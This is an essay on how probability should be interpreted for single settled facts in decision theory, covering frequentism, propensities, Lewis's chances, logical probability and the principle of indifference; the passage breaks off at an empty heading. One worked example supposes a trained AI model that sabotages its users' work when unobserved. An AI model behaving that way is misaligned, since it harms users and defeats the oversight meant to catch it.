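# Probability for one-off facts: evidential and physical readings in decision theory

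## Choosing when the answer is a fact nobody knows

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose when the results of a choice depend on something they do not know. Often the unknown thing lies in the future, like tomorrow's weather, but it can also be a settled fact. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, but a bystander who can bet on heads still has to decide what the bet is worth. Half the prize seems about right, though it is much less clear what that half measures.

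In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter imagines asking people for their probability that a coin will land heads. Before the toss they happily say "50–50". Then he tosses it, takes a quick look, covers it and asks for their probability that it is heads now. He expects most people to hesitate and then grudgingly repeat their answer. The randomness has gone and only their ignorance is left, so the uncertainty has changed from aleatory (about a future nobody can know) to epistemic (about something one could know but doesn't). He asks for *your* probability because he has seen the coin and would value a bet on heads at either nothing or the full prize. He sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show audiences that even their first "50–50" depended on trusting him.

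People put money on facts of this kind. Under the British *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, they can insure a ship or cargo "lost or not lost". The cover then holds even if the loss happened before the two sides made the contract, unless the owner knew about it and the insurer didn't. So an underwriter can insure a cargo that may already have sunk. If the cargo is worth £1,000,000 and the underwriter puts the probability that it has sunk at 2%, the policy has to cost at least £20,000 to be worth selling.

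### Probability, utility and expected utility

Most mathematical work on probability starts from axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is below zero (P(A) ≥ 0). The whole set of possibilities has probability 1 (P(Ω) = 1). If two possibilities A and B exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities (P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)). So if each face of a die has probability 1/6, an even number has probability 3/6, and if heads has probability p, tails has probability 1 − p.

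The probability axioms let us calculate some probabilities from others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, they do not supply the starting numbers, apart from 1 for the whole set of possibilities and 0 for the empty set. Assigning heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each satisfies the axioms, but so does assigning them 0.9 and 0.1. Length and mass also satisfy the axioms, on a suitable scale, though nobody thinks they are probabilities.

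A more awkward example for settled facts is the rule that assigns 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one. This rule satisfies all the axioms. It gives the right answer for the covered coin, but is of no use to anyone who hasn't looked under the hand. The encyclopedia excludes it by requiring that an interpretation of probability allow numbers between 0 and 1. It also requires that an interpretation make clear how probabilities figure in rational decisions, and this second requirement matters most here.

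A decision also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is by the decision-maker's lights. They are usually not sums of money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not, because the same ducats are worth more to the pauper. The expected utility of an act is then the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

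EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Under expected utility theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

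The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If the 5, 10 and 0 become 4, 8 and 2, the order stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

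The same arithmetic applies whether the unknown state lies in the future or is already settled, and textbooks use both kinds of example without noting the difference. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers spending a year on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Life on board is worth 200 if the boat is sound and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home is worth 100. If the probability that the boat is sound is 50%, going to sea has an expected value of 110 and is the better choice. The hull is already sound or rotten when the choice is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the companion entry on rivals to expected utility, uses another standard example, in which a cook may add an egg to an omelette. The egg is already fresh or rotten when the cook decides whether to crack it.

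### Three things "probability" can mean

Physical probability is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay within 10,000 years. Evidential probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, such as how strongly detectives' findings point to one suspect. Credence is a particular person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1.

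Before a fair coin is tossed, the credence, evidential probability and physical probability of heads are normally all about a half, so there is little reason to distinguish them. They can differ once the coin has landed and is hidden under a hand. Suppose it is under a left hand, and a superstitious gambler believes that coins under a left hand show heads, so his credence in heads is 0.95. His evidence still supports heads and tails equally, so the evidential probability is a half. The physical probability is less clear, because coins of this sort land heads about half the time, but this one has already landed, and it is hard to see what tendency towards heads it could still have.

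The expected utility formula works with credences, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formalism leaves this choice open. Many theorists use credences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book gave the theory its best-known axioms, used objective chances. The choice affects how theorists describe a gamble. In the objective version, a gamble is a lottery whose probabilities are part of its description, such as a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. In the subjective version, a gamble is a list of what happens in each possible state (a large omelette if the egg is fresh, a ruined one if it is rotten), and the person choosing supplies the probabilities. Settled facts fit the subjective version easily, but theorists disagree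 about whether they fit the objective one at all.

The word "evidential" has a different meaning in evidential decision theory, which is a rule for choosing. This rule weights each outcome by its probability given that one performs the act, even if the act is only a sign of the outcome and doesn't cause it. Its rival, causal decision theory, leaves such signs out. The two rules disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already put money in a box, or left it empty, based on a forecast of what the chooser will do. Evidential probability is about what the numbers mean, and someone can use it under either rule. The rules give the same advice when the act is no evidence about the state and the act and state together settle the outcome. Both conditions hold for the covered coin. Betting on heads doesn't turn the coin over, and it isn't a clue to how the coin landed.

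### A model that has the trait or lacks it

Suppose an AI developer has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer worries that the model has a harmful trait, such as a disposition to sabotage its users' work when unobserved. Let H be the claim that this model has the trait. The developer has run all the tests there is time for and has two options.

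| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −1000 | +10 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Write p for the probability of H. Then

EU(deploy) = p × (−1000) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 1010p

and EU(hold back) = 0. Deploying is the better option when 10 − 1010p is above zero, which means when p is below 10/1010, or about 0.99%. At exactly that value the two options tie.

Doctors have used the same calculation for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease when no further test is available. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is how much treatment helps a sick patient and harm is how much it hurts a healthy one. Holding the model back corresponds to treating the patient. It saves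 1000 if the trait is there and gives up 10 if it isn't, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 1000/10) = 1/101, the same 0.99%. Whether the patient has the disease is also a settled fact, and doctors still use probabilities to decide on treatment.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against a mistake that is easy to make with the AI version. If the definition of the disease includes the bad outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, that outcome is counted in both the probability and the utility. So H has to mean that the model has the trait, not that the release ends badly. The −1000 is the value of releasing a model with the trait, taking into account that the trait might do great damage, do a little, or never show.

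The break-even value depends on the stakes. If the harm were −100, it would be 10/110, about 9.1%. If the harm were −10,000, it would be about 0.1%. The figures 10 and −1000 are illustrative, not measured. When the possible loss is a hundred times the possible gain, the decision depends on small differences between small probabilities. Deploying has an expected utility of 4.95 at p = 0.5% and −40.5 at p = 5%, yet many people would call the trait "unlikely" in both cases. Spiegelhalter illustrates the danger of such vague wording with the planned invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military advisers gave it a 30% chance of success, the report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and the Bay of Pigs landing went ahead and failed.

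So the developer needs a fairly precise number, but it isn't clear what that number would measure. Training is over and the weights are fixed, so H is already either true or false of them, and no random event remains that could determine which. Chance may still affect which requests users send, but that changes what a model with the trait would do, so it belongs in the −1000.

One answer is that p is 1 if the model has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. This is the truth-value rule again, and a developer who could apply it would already know whether to deploy. Another answer is that p is the share of similar models that turned out to have the trait. If that share is 3 in 200, or 1.5%, deploying has an expected utility of −5.15, so the developer keeps the model in the laboratory. Or p might be how strongly everything known about this particular model, including its test results, supports H. If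 that is 0.5%, the developer deploys the model, so the choice between these two readings changes the decision. Or p might be how strongly the person who signs the release believes H, which could be almost anything.

### The separate questions

It helps to keep four questions apart here, because arguments about single cases tend to run them together.

Spiegelhalter thinks that numerical probabilities are not objective properties of the world, or even estimates of them, except in a few special settings such as roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and perhaps quantum physics. He takes this from Bruno de Finetti, the Italian actuary who wrote that "probability does not exist", and concludes that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects to that conclusion. De Finetti denied that probabilities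 exist in nature as masses and temperatures do, but he considered them real as coherent degrees of belief, not a useful fiction. On either view the developer may have a p, but it won't be a hidden physical quantity of the model.

Accounts differ on what fixes p, if there is a p. De Finetti identified a person's probability for an event with the price at which that person would swap a sure sum for a prize that depends on the event. This explains what it means to give the covered coin a probability of a half, but it also allows the superstitious gambler's 0.95. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that two rational people with the same information should ideally assign the same probability. A person may also have no single probability for H. They might buy a bet on H at 0.3% and sell it only at 3%, with the break-even value somewhere in between.

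One might argue that expected utility is undefined for a choice like this one, because the P in the formula has to be a physical chance, and without a chance there is nothing to multiply the utilities by. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer that openly favours the subjective view, illustrates a version of this dispute with the 2016 US presidential election. A caricature of a frequentist, who reads probabilities as frequencies, says that the election has no probability because it happens only once. A more realistic frequentist accepts a bet on it at very good odds, but thinks that such reasoning has no place in a scientific journal. On the realistic view, people can act on such numbers, but it remains open how much the numbers should count when a developer has to justify a release to others.

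Finally, suppose the developer has a value for p and the sum is well defined. Why should that sum guide a single choice? A walker who follows the rule about umbrellas on hundreds of walks can expect to do well on average, but the developer releases this model only once. At p = 0.5%, the expected utility of deploying is 4.95, while the actual utility will be either 10 or −1000.

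## Physical readings: frequencies, propensities and chances

On a physical reading, the covered coin's probability of one half must be a fact about coins and tosses, regardless of what the bettor knows. Theorists have looked for that fact in the results of many tosses, in the arrangement that produces them, and in the single toss itself. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2018) calls a theory "groupist" if it treats probability as an attribute of groups and "individualist" if it treats probability as an attribute of single cases.

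Dawid collects public statements that give a probability for a single case, and some of them concern settled facts. In May 2011 President Obama said that the decision to raid Osama bin Laden's suspected hiding place had been "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there, although he either was or wasn't. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put a probability of at least 95% on human influence having been the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century, which also concerns the past. Anyone who interprets these probabilities physically has to say what in the world the 55% and the 95% measure.

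### Frequencies

In finite frequentism, the probability of an attribute in a finite reference class is the share of the class's members that actually have it. If a coin lands heads 493 times in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads in that class of tosses is 0.493. We can find this probability by counting, without assuming anything beyond events that actually occur.

A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. So finite frequentism gives the covered coin the same useless answer as the rule that assigns 1 to truths and 0 to falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that longer runs have problems too. On this view, a coin tossed an odd number of times can't have a probability of heads of exactly a half, and a thousand tosses are also a single trial of a thousand-toss experiment. Counting the toss as a member of the class of all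 coin tosses can restore the half, but that number then describes the class. Some classes also give useless numbers. Half the members of a class made up of a philosopher, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest are under seven feet tall, but that frequency is no reasonable basis for a bet on the philosopher's height.

Richard von Mises replaced the finite class with an infinite sequence, which he called a collective. In a collective of coin tosses, the share of heads must approach a limit, and that limit is the probability of heads. The limit must also be the same in any infinite subsequence picked out by a rule that uses only earlier results. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on has a limit of a half, but it isn't a collective, because the rule "take each toss that follows a tail" picks out only heads.

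Von Mises accepted that single cases therefore have no probability. "We can say nothing about the probability of death of an individual", he wrote, even if we know that person's health in detail. By the same reasoning, the covered coin has no probability of heads. According to the encyclopedia, he understated the consequence, because a million people don't form an infinite sequence either. The limit also depends on the order of the cases. Half of the whole numbers are even in their usual order, but if we rearrange them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, the share of even numbers tends to a quarter. Tosses have an order in time, but a hospital's patients could be listed by date of birth, date of admission or surname.

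Hans Reichenbach also defined probability as a limiting frequency, but he thought that people need numbers for single cases because they act on single cases. He therefore assigned a single case the frequency found in the narrowest class that contains it and has reliable statistics. If it rains on 30% of days that follow weather like today's, one treats rain tomorrow as having a probability of 30%. The same method gives the covered coin a probability of one half. On his account, however, that probability is a property of the class, not of the coin, and applying it to the coin is a betting policy that needs a separate defence.

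### Propensities

Karl Popper wanted to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1,600 years is 1/2". In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a propensity, a disposition of a physical set-up to produce a certain kind of result. In a coin toss, the set-up includes both the coin and the way someone tosses it.

Propensity theorists disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to produce. In long-run theories, including Popper's early version, repeatable conditions tend to produce certain frequencies. A fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws, so the sixth doesn't measure the strength of the tendency. In single-case theories, such as those of James Fetzer, David Miller and the later Popper, the die has a weak tendency to land on three on this particular throw, and the sixth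 measures the strength of that tendency. In *Single-case probabilities*, Miller (1991) defends propensity as the only existing objectivist account that makes proper sense of both single cases and long runs, though he then outlines a rival of his own.

Neither version helps much with a coin that has already landed. A long-run propensity belongs to the conditions of tossing, which are the same whether this coin shows heads or tails. A single-case propensity belongs to the particular toss, but it is a tendency towards a result, and this toss already has one. Donald Gillies, who holds a long-run theory, also objects that nobody could test a claim about a single-case propensity, because one toss gives one result, which could have happened under any propensity strictly between 0 and 1. He thinks probabilities for individual cases can only be credences.

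### Chance at a time

David Lewis tried to define single-case chances in terms of the pattern of actual events. In his best-system account, the laws of nature are the theorems of whichever true description of the universe best combines simplicity with strength, meaning how much it covers. A list of every coin toss would be strong but too long to be simple. Lewis therefore allowed probabilistic theories, and judged them also by fit, which is how probable they make the actual course of events. "Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads" is short and fits the record well. The chances are the probabilities that the best theory assigns.

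This improves on counting. An atom of a very rare kind can have a chance of decaying within a year, even if it is the only one, because a general law covers it along with more common atoms. The class of the philosopher and the sandcastle no longer matters, since no simple theory of the universe would include it. But the pattern of events can still mislead, as when a fair coin lands heads nine times out of ten.

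Lewis also held that a chance always belongs to a particular time. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, quotes his 1980 statement of how to find it: take any reasonable initial credences and condition them on the complete history of the world up to that time, together with the complete theory of chance. In symbols,

Ch_t(A) = C(A | H_t and T)

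where C is the initial credence function, H_t is the history up to time t and T is the theory of chance. If the coin landed heads before t, then H_t includes the landing, and the probability of heads given a history that includes heads is 1. If it landed tails, the probability is 0.

Suppose a prize depends on three heads in a row. Before the first toss, the chance of winning is 1/8. It rises to 1/4 after one head, 1/2 after two and 1 after three, while a tail at any point takes it to 0, where it stays. The chance of winning therefore has to be given for a particular time. Richard Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, likewise takes chances to be indexed to times and to give probability 1 to every truth already settled. Whether bin Laden was in the house was already settled when Obama ordered the raid, so the chance that he was there was 0 or 1, and the 55% must have measured something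 else.

If determinism is true, the same holds for the future. The state of the world this morning, together with the laws, entails how a coin will land this afternoon, so the chance of heads is already 0 or 1. Lewis held that chances between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism. Under determinism, a coin before its toss and a covered coin would differ only in what people can find out about them.

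Barry Loewer keeps the best-system account but rejects that conclusion. A simple theory of a deterministic world might include a probability distribution over how the world began, as statistical mechanics does when it adds one to Newton's laws. Such a theory can give a future toss a chance of a half if the world before the toss is described coarsely, without the exact position and speed of every particle. Once the description includes how the coin landed, the chance of heads is 0 or 1 again. Loewer's account may therefore allow chances between 0 and 1 for future events in a deterministic world, but not for the covered coin, which has already landed.

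### Quoting the chance of the process

The covered coin's present chance of showing heads may be 0 or 1, but the process that put it there had a chance of a half of producing heads. Someone who wants a physical probability for the coin could use that earlier chance instead.

This works well for the covered coin because nothing since the toss has given the bettor any clue, and many people probably have this in mind when they repeat "50–50". Suppose instead that the person covering the coin looks first, and offers bets on heads only if it shows tails. The toss still had a one-half chance of heads, but anyone who accepts the bet will lose. Marine insurers face the same danger from an owner who already knows that the ship is lost. The chance of the process is a good guide only if the case wasn't selected for the decision-maker in a way that depends on the outcome.

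Evidence causes a similar difficulty. Suppose each fuse a machine makes has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a test flags 90% of faulty fuses and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 fuses, about 200 are faulty, and the test flags about 180 of those and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. So about 27% of flagged fuses (180 of 670) are faulty. An electrician holding a flagged fuse should use 27%, although the machine had only a 2% chance of making it faulty.

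A frequentist can get the 27% by counting how many flagged fuses are faulty, but the figure is harder to explain as a single-case propensity. A faulty fuse may have a tendency to set off the test, but the flag can't have a tendency to cause the fault, since the fault came first. Bayes' theorem uses the probability of a flag given a fault to calculate the probability of a fault given a flag, whereas causal tendencies run only from cause to effect. Paul Humphreys, who raised this problem in 1985, argued that propensities therefore don't obey the ordinary probability calculus. The problem is serious for settled facts because much of the evidence about them consists of their effects.

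The retreat also requires a decision about what the process was. A toss by hand may have a chance of a half, while a toss by this thumb at this speed may not. For a trained AI model, the process would presumably be its training, and someone would have to decide what counts as running it again. For bin Laden's house, it is hard to say what the repeatable process would be. One could imagine rerunning the history of the world many times and counting how often he turned up there, but Dawid, who discusses this idea for the weather, finds it closer to science fiction than to science.

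### The reference class problem

Suppose a pension fund last heard from a woman ten years ago, when she was 60 and both smoked and ran regularly. It has to decide how much money to keep for her, so it wants to know the probability that she has died. It has ten years of records for 10,000 people of the same age (the figures are invented).

| Class | Members | Deaths within ten years | Death rate |
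|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Smokers | 2,000 | 320 | 16% |
| Runners | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Smokers who ran | 50 | 6 | 12% |

She belongs to all four classes, and each gives a correct frequency. The narrowest class is the most like her, which is a reason to use it, but it has only 50 people, and six deaths among them are compatible with an underlying rate of anything from about 6% to 24%, on a standard 95% interval. The class could also be narrowed further, since she was left-handed, married and a former nurse. Each added detail makes the class more like her and leaves fewer people in it, until she is the only member and the rate is 0 or 1.

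If the fund had no figures for smokers who ran, it couldn't work them out from the other rows. Between 0 and 40 of those 50 people could have died (0% to 80%) without changing any other total in the table. Averaging the rates for smokers and runners gives 10%. Treating smoking as doubling the general rate and running as halving it gives 8%. Each calculation relies on an assumption about how smoking and running interact that doesn't come from the frequencies. Devanesan makes the same point with two drugs. Doctors know what each drug does alone, but taken together, the drugs might add to each other's effects, cancel them out or do harm.

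Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentism, and often as a fatal one. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations also face it, though his argument is much stronger against some of these than others.

It works best against the classical view, on which a probability is the number of favourable outcomes divided by the number of equally possible ones. Dawid gives the example of tossing two coins. Someone can list the outcomes as no heads, one head and two heads, which makes the probability of two heads 1/3, or as four ordered outcomes, which makes it 1/4. The classical view gives no reason to prefer either list. It applies equally to long-run propensities, because they belong to repeatable conditions and the missing woman's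 life is an instance of many such conditions at once.

A single-case propensity depends on the whole physical situation, so there is no reference class to choose, and the reference class problem doesn't arise in its original form. But we can't read its value from a table of death rates. Hájek objects that interpretations that escape the problem this way don't make clear why probability should guide anyone's actions.

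Logical probability, a form of evidential probability, also partly avoids the reference class problem. If the evidence is everything the fund knows, the fund doesn't have to choose a class. But it still has to work out how strongly "smoked and ran" supports "has died" when there are few statistics on people who did both. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to define such support by formal rules, at first assumed there was one correct measure of it and later allowed many.

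Devanesan reports Hájek's argument against subjectivists as a dilemma. If credences only have to obey the probability axioms, the reference class problem disappears, but someone is then allowed to be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow. If credences also have to respect known frequencies, the believer must decide which frequencies to use, and the problem returns. This seems right, but it is a weaker result than the one against frequentists, because a frequentist has no probability at all without a reference class, while a subjectivist has one but can't show that it is the right one.

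Hájek separates the question of what the probability is from the question of which probability to use. He would answer the first by treating all probability as conditional. The woman's probability of having died is 16% given that she smoked and 4% given that she ran, and the two figures don't conflict. He concedes that this leaves the second question open, and the pension fund needs an answer to that one.

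### Deciding on propensities alone

Max Albert thinks that physical probabilities can support a decision without degrees of belief. In *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory* (2018), he asks whether following a given decision theory is in people's own interest. Following the Bayesian theory, which uses credences, does not seem to him to be. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is closely linked to propensities, and someone who believes in propensities would accept that following it is in their interest, at least in simple problems.

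Bradley offers a different kind of support, arguing that known chances should guide choice directly, as well as by shaping what people believe. For example, an urn might hold 1 red ball, 10 black and 89 white. Two lottery tickets each pay $1,000 if a red ball is drawn, but the first also pays $10 for black and the second pays $10 for white. The second ticket is plainly better because it has the same chance of the top prize and a higher chance of the $10. A buyer can see this without measuring utilities or consulting anyone's opinions.

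Albert had already claimed in 2007 that decisions based on given propensities need nothing subjective added. He restated the propensity theory using an objectivist version of Judea Pearl's approach to causality, and held that this solves both the reference class problem and Humphreys's problem. The fuse example shows how such an approach might work. The propensities run from the machine to the fault and from the fault to the flag. The 27% can be calculated from the other numbers and isn't a further propensity of the flag.

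The electrician can even decide without asking about the finished fuse, by comparing policies before the machine starts. Suppose using a sound fuse is worth 10, using a faulty one is worth −100 and throwing a fuse away is worth 0. For every 10,000 fuses, a policy of using flagged fuses is worth 490 × 10 − 180 × 100 = −13,100, and a policy of discarding them is worth 0. This comparison uses only the chances of future events, but the better policy is also sensible for a fuse that is already faulty or sound.

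Physical readings can go about this far with a settled fact, which is further than their critics often allow. But they depend on the relevant chances being given. Albert's electrician knows the machine, the test and both error rates, and Bradley's principle likewise applies to people who know the chances. Obama's advisers had no such machine to consult. Someone unsure whether the relevant propensity is 2% or 20% needs weights for those two possibilities, and the weights usually aren't propensities of anything.

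### One patient's risk

Doctors face this difficulty daily, because they have to use evidence about groups to tell patients about their own risks. Dawid quotes Angelina Jolie's account of her decision to have a preventive double mastectomy. Her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, but she added that the risk is different for each woman. If so, it isn't obvious what makes 87% the right number for her.

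Dawid calls the usual approach "group to individual" inference. It starts from frequencies in a population and uses them to estimate the risk for one member. He concludes that nobody can do this in an entirely satisfactory way.

Jonathan Fuller reached a similar view about evidence-based medicine in 2020. As Devanesan reports the argument, if 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years, it doesn't follow that each member has a 3% propensity to have one. The rates in common subgroups run from under 1% to over 50%, and if determinism is true, every individual's probability might be 0 or 1, with 3% of them at 1. Fuller therefore proposed reading a patient's probability as the doctor's credence. A doctor who knows only the population rate should be 3% confident that the patient will have a heart attack, and one who knows more can use clinical judgment.

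Devanesan replies that calling the answer a credence doesn't tell the doctor which rate to use when several apply, as with a diabetic who smokes and is also an athlete. Unless evidence constrains "clinical judgment", it could be anything. In Devanesan's view, credences are meant to track propensities, and the main difficulty is estimating those propensities. He favours an account by Mauricio Suárez, who argues in *The Chances of Propensities* that chances are probability functions indexed to the conditions that generate the outcomes. On this account, a doctor could test a claim about one patient against the frequency in a suitable population.

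Devanesan's account is at least possible for a heart attack that may or may not happen. But if the question is whether the patient already has a blocked artery, the chance is now 0 or 1, so a credence that tracked it perfectly would be 1 if the artery is blocked and 0 if it isn't. The doctor's 3% then measures uncertainty, as Fuller holds, though Devanesan is still right that the doctor needs a reason for 3% and not 10%.

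Dawid also tries the opposite direction, from individual to group, starting with a risk for each individual and asking what those risks imply about frequencies. Suppose it rains on 50% of days with a cloudy morning and on 10% of days with a clear one, and half of all mornings are cloudy. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day will be right on average, since it rains on 30% of days. But anyone can pick out the cloudy days in advance and show that 30% is too low for them. If the only information is whether the morning is cloudy, the forecasts that pass every such check are 50% for cloudy days and 10% for clear ones.

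Dawid finds that this approach leads to essentially unique values for individual risks, but usually nobody can compute them. The values are also relative to a specified body of information, so a forecaster with a barometer would need different values from one who only looks at the clouds. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reaches a compatible result about using statistics and machine learning to predict many individual cases at once. Working at scale helps reduce the reference class problem, but the same tools can't solve it for one individual.

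## Evidential readings: support from evidence and degrees of belief

On an evidential reading, every probability is relative to a body of information, as Dawid's individual risks are. The probability that the covered coin shows heads is one half given what the bystander knows, and 0 or 1 given what the person who looked knows, so neither number is a property of the coin.

In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, Appleby (2004) recommends an evidential reading to physicists, most of whom have applied probability statements only to ensembles (large collections of similar systems). If probabilities are logical constructs and not physical quantities, they apply directly to single events, whether or not those events have already happened.

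It is easy to assign a probability to a ship's having already sunk, but harder to say why 2% is a better number than 20%. Keynes, Carnap and Timothy Williamson appeal to the evidence, which they think supports a proposition to some degree regardless of what anyone believes. Ramsey and de Finetti appeal to the person's other beliefs. Jaynes and Jon Williamson think the evidence should determine what the person believes. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, advises against forcing such concepts into a single meaning and would treat each as a separate subject with its own mathematics. But they compete when someone has to make a decision, because the expected utility formula can use only one probability for the sinking.

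### Support as a relation between evidence and proposition

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes described probability as a logical relation between propositions, with entailment as its extreme case. If every bird in an aviary is black, it follows that the one behind the hut is black, so the evidence supports that conclusion to degree 1. If 90 of the 100 birds are black, the support is weaker but still considerable. We can write c(h, e) for the degree to which evidence e supports hypothesis h.

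On this view, a probability for a settled fact is right if it equals c(h, e), where e is all the evidence the person has. The underwriter's 2% may be right even if the ship has already sunk. If two people with the same evidence give different probabilities, at least one of them is wrong. Frank Ramsey objected that he couldn't perceive these relations and that other people disagreed about what they were.

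Carnap tried to calculate degrees of evidential support. Suppose there are three sealed boxes, a, b and c, each of which either contains a coin or doesn't. There are eight possible arrangements. If each gets a weight of 1/8, finding a coin in box a gives no evidence about box c, because c contains a coin in exactly half of the arrangements where a does. Carnap preferred to divide the weight equally among the possible total numbers of coins, and then divide each total's share equally among the arrangements that produce it.

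| Coins in the boxes | Weight of the total | Number of ways | Weight of each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The cases in which box a has a coin have a total weight of 1/2. Those in which a and c both have one have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. So a coin in box a supports there being one in box c to degree (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, up from 1/2 before anyone opened a box. This looks more like how people learn from experience.

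Carnap considered this weighting simple and natural, but infinitely many others also allow learning, and he later described a whole family of them. Suppose things of some sort come in k varieties, and s_j of the s examined so far belonged to variety j. The probability that the next one does too is

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

where λ is a positive number that controls how slowly the evidence takes over from an equal division. Suppose marbles come in three colours, 8 of the 10 drawn so far were red, and someone holds an eleventh in a closed fist. With λ = 3, the probability that it is red is 9/13, or about 69%. With λ = 30, it is 18/40, or 45%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that any particular choice of λ is arbitrary, which undermines the claim that the resulting number is a matter of logic. The numbers also depend on which predicates the language contains, and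 scientists change their language as they learn more.

Timothy Williamson kept the objective relation of support but gave up the idea that formal rules define it. He takes a person's evidence to be what the person knows, and assumes a starting probability distribution P, which measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". The evidential probability of a hypothesis h is P(h | e), where e is everything the person knows. This can differ from both chance and belief. A proposed law of nature may be improbable on present evidence although its chance of being true is 1, and the evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis of which everyone is irrationally certain.

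Williamson declines to define P by a way of measuring it, and thinks that demands for such definitions do harm in science too. This is a reasonable defense of the concept, but it doesn't help much with a particular decision. Two underwriters who know the same things about a ship can't both be right if their probabilities differ, yet neither has a procedure for showing that the other is wrong. James Joyce doubts that evidential probabilities exist at all. Another proposal is to read them as the credences a perfectly rational person would have on the same evidence. Eder defended this reading in 2023, but Williamson rejects it.

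### The principle of indifference

Giving equal weight to each of the eight arrangements of boxes applies the principle of indifference, as does giving equal weight to each of the four totals. The principle holds that alternatives are equally probable if one knows of no reason to favour any of them. Keynes named it, though he criticised it. It gives each side of the covered coin a probability of one half, and if a prize is behind one of three doors, it gives each door one third.

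The principle of indifference can give different answers depending on how one divides the cases. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides up to one foot long, and one of them is inside a wrapped parcel. Someone offers a bet that costs £30 and pays £100 if the cube's side is no longer than six inches.

| Quantity treated as evenly spread | Winning range | Probability | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
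| Length of side, 0 to 1 foot | up to 1/2 | 1/2 | £50 |
| Area of a face, 0 to 1 square foot | up to 1/4 | 1/4 | £25 |
| Volume, 0 to 1 cubic foot | up to 1/8 | 1/8 | £12.50 |

Each row describes the same cubes and the same bet. If money is a fair measure of utility here, a bettor who reasons from length should take the bet and one who reasons from volume should refuse it, even though both have the same information. Joseph Bertrand published paradoxes of this type in 1889.

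Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that problems in which we have the same knowledge get the same probabilities. We restate the problem in ways that leave it essentially unchanged, and accept only an assignment of probabilities that stays the same under every restatement. Sometimes exactly one assignment does. But physics gives us a reason to be cautious about dividing up the possibilities by reflection alone. Different ways of counting the arrangements of particles lead to different statistics, and only experiments could show that photons follow one kind, electrons another, and no known particles a third, the Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics.

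The principle works best where there is positive evidence that the cases are alike. People know a great deal about coins, and most of it bears equally on heads and tails. Nobody has comparable knowledge about "the ship sank" and "the ship didn't sink", so having two possibilities is no reason to give each a probability of one half. If it were, splitting the first into "sank in a storm" and "sank for another reason" would raise the probability of sinking to two thirds. The same problem arises for arguments that count the goals an AI system might have acquired in training.

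### Degrees of belief and how to measure them

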